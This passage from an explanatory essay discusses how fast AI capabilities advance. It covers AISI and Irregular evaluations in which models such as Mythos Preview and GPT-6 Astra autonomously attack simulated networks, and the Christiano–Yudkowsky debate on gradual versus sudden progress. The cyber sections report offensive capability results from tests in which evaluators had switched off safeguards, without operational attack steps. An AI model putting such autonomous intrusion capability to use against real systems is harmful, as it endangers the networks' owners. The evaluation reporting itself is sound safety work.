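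The number of steps completed rose much less than the number of full solutions, which on its own makes this look like a new ability. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If all the steps were equally hard and an attack ended at the first failure, those averages would correspond to reliabilities of about 97.6 and 95.3 percent per step, so the error rate would have roughly halved.

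The same calculation predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish about 22 percent of the time and Mythos Preview about 46 percent, but they actually finished 0 in 10 and 3 in 10 times. Some steps are probably much harder than others, so a model can get stuck at the same one every time. Passing that step might be a real jump in one skill, like the separate pieces in Michaud's theory.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, which the earlier version had never solved. AISI also measures time horizons on shorter security tasks, as METR does but at 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that these time horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months.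 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because they succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, the large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models remains to be explained.

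Graded scores also rose a great deal, though less abruptly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. The average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent on a set of complete attack scenarios. On a set of real software and hardware targets, it rose from 14 to 63 percent for easy tasks, from 15 to 30 for medium ones and from 17 to 39 for hard ones. Neither model solved any tasks in the hardest category. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at easy and hard tasks, so the difficulty labels can't be very accurate.

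One possible explanation is that the new models recover better from mistakes. If a model succeeds at each step of the 20-step task 80 percent of the time, it finishes the task 1 percent of the time with one try per step. If it notices each failure and can retry up to twice, its chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent, and it finishes 85 percent of the time, even though it is no more likely to succeed on any single try. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. This behavior fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

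A pass rate also can't show further progress once it reaches the maximum. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but the median solution took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168. The pass rate therefore has one large jump, with no change before or after it, while the cost of a solution kept falling. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI found a new idea between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 or continued with existing methods, and the test result is compatible with both.

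### Whether strong results have weaker predecessors

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made the best-known argument for expecting gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds a very powerful system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. When many people are trying to achieve something, a crude version is usually possible earlier and already worth having, so the strong version improves on the crude one.

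He applied the same reasoning to chimpanzees, Yudkowsky's favourite example of a small change with huge consequences. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build and use technology, so they were far worse at it than an animal with a brain that good could have been. Once that ability began to matter for survival, it could improve very quickly. AI companies, by contrast, have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should have left fewer easy gains.

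The history of the transformer mostly fits Christiano's argument. Attention was already part of recurrent translation programs in 2014, and the 2017 design was at first only a modest improvement on them, so even the largest recent insight was weak at first. People had also been building steadily better Go programs for years before AlphaGo Zero, so its three days of training are a weaker counterexample than they seem.

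In mathematics, too, weaker results came first, with Olympiad silver in 2024 and gold in 2025 before the unit distance conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Each result was well beyond the one before, but AI had already been of some use in each field. Progress was also very fast, with only 28 months between the silver medal and the Riemann hypothesis.

Yudkowsky had been less surprised by that speed than Christiano. In early 2022, Christiano published odds of about 8 percent that an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky published odds of at least 16 percent. The gold-standard results of 2025 therefore favoured Yudkowsky's forecast by at least 2 to 1. But the forecasts were about how quickly progress would come, so fast, continuous improvement would have favoured him as much as a sudden jump.

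Yudkowsky replied to the general argument in a 2021 discussion with Christiano, saying that a smooth curve for something like loss doesn't show when a particular ability will arrive or what its consequences will be. He and Byrnes think improvement is normally gradual while people refine a method, with a change of method as the exception. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, but he argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that they do happen, giving examples such as the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

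AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for clues about AI, searched for sudden jumps in technological progress and found ten, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the increase in explosive power per kilogram that came with the first nuclear weapons. Because AI Impacts was looking for such jumps, the count is not an estimate of how often a typical technology has one.

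Both sides can cite the nuclear chain reaction. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others, and the outcome depends on k, the average number of further splits each one causes. After 1,000 rounds, activity falls to 0.004 percent of its starting level if k is 0.99 and grows about 21,000-fold if k is 1.01. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 by adding layers of uranium and graphite and measuring how close k was to 1. Christiano can point out that k rose gradually and the team saw the reaction coming, while Yudkowsky can point out that someone watching only for a self-sustaining reaction would have seen nothing until it started.

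Byrnes expects a brain-like program to behave in this second way. One commenter on his essay replied, much as Christiano might, that an incomplete version would probably come first. The record of the past decade can't settle this, since on Byrnes's account every system in it uses the same kind of method, trained largely on human text. He expects smooth progress within that method, as do Christiano and the defenders of scaling. Such progress is some evidence against the view that building language models as capable as today's would take a series of separate breakthroughs, each visible as a large step.
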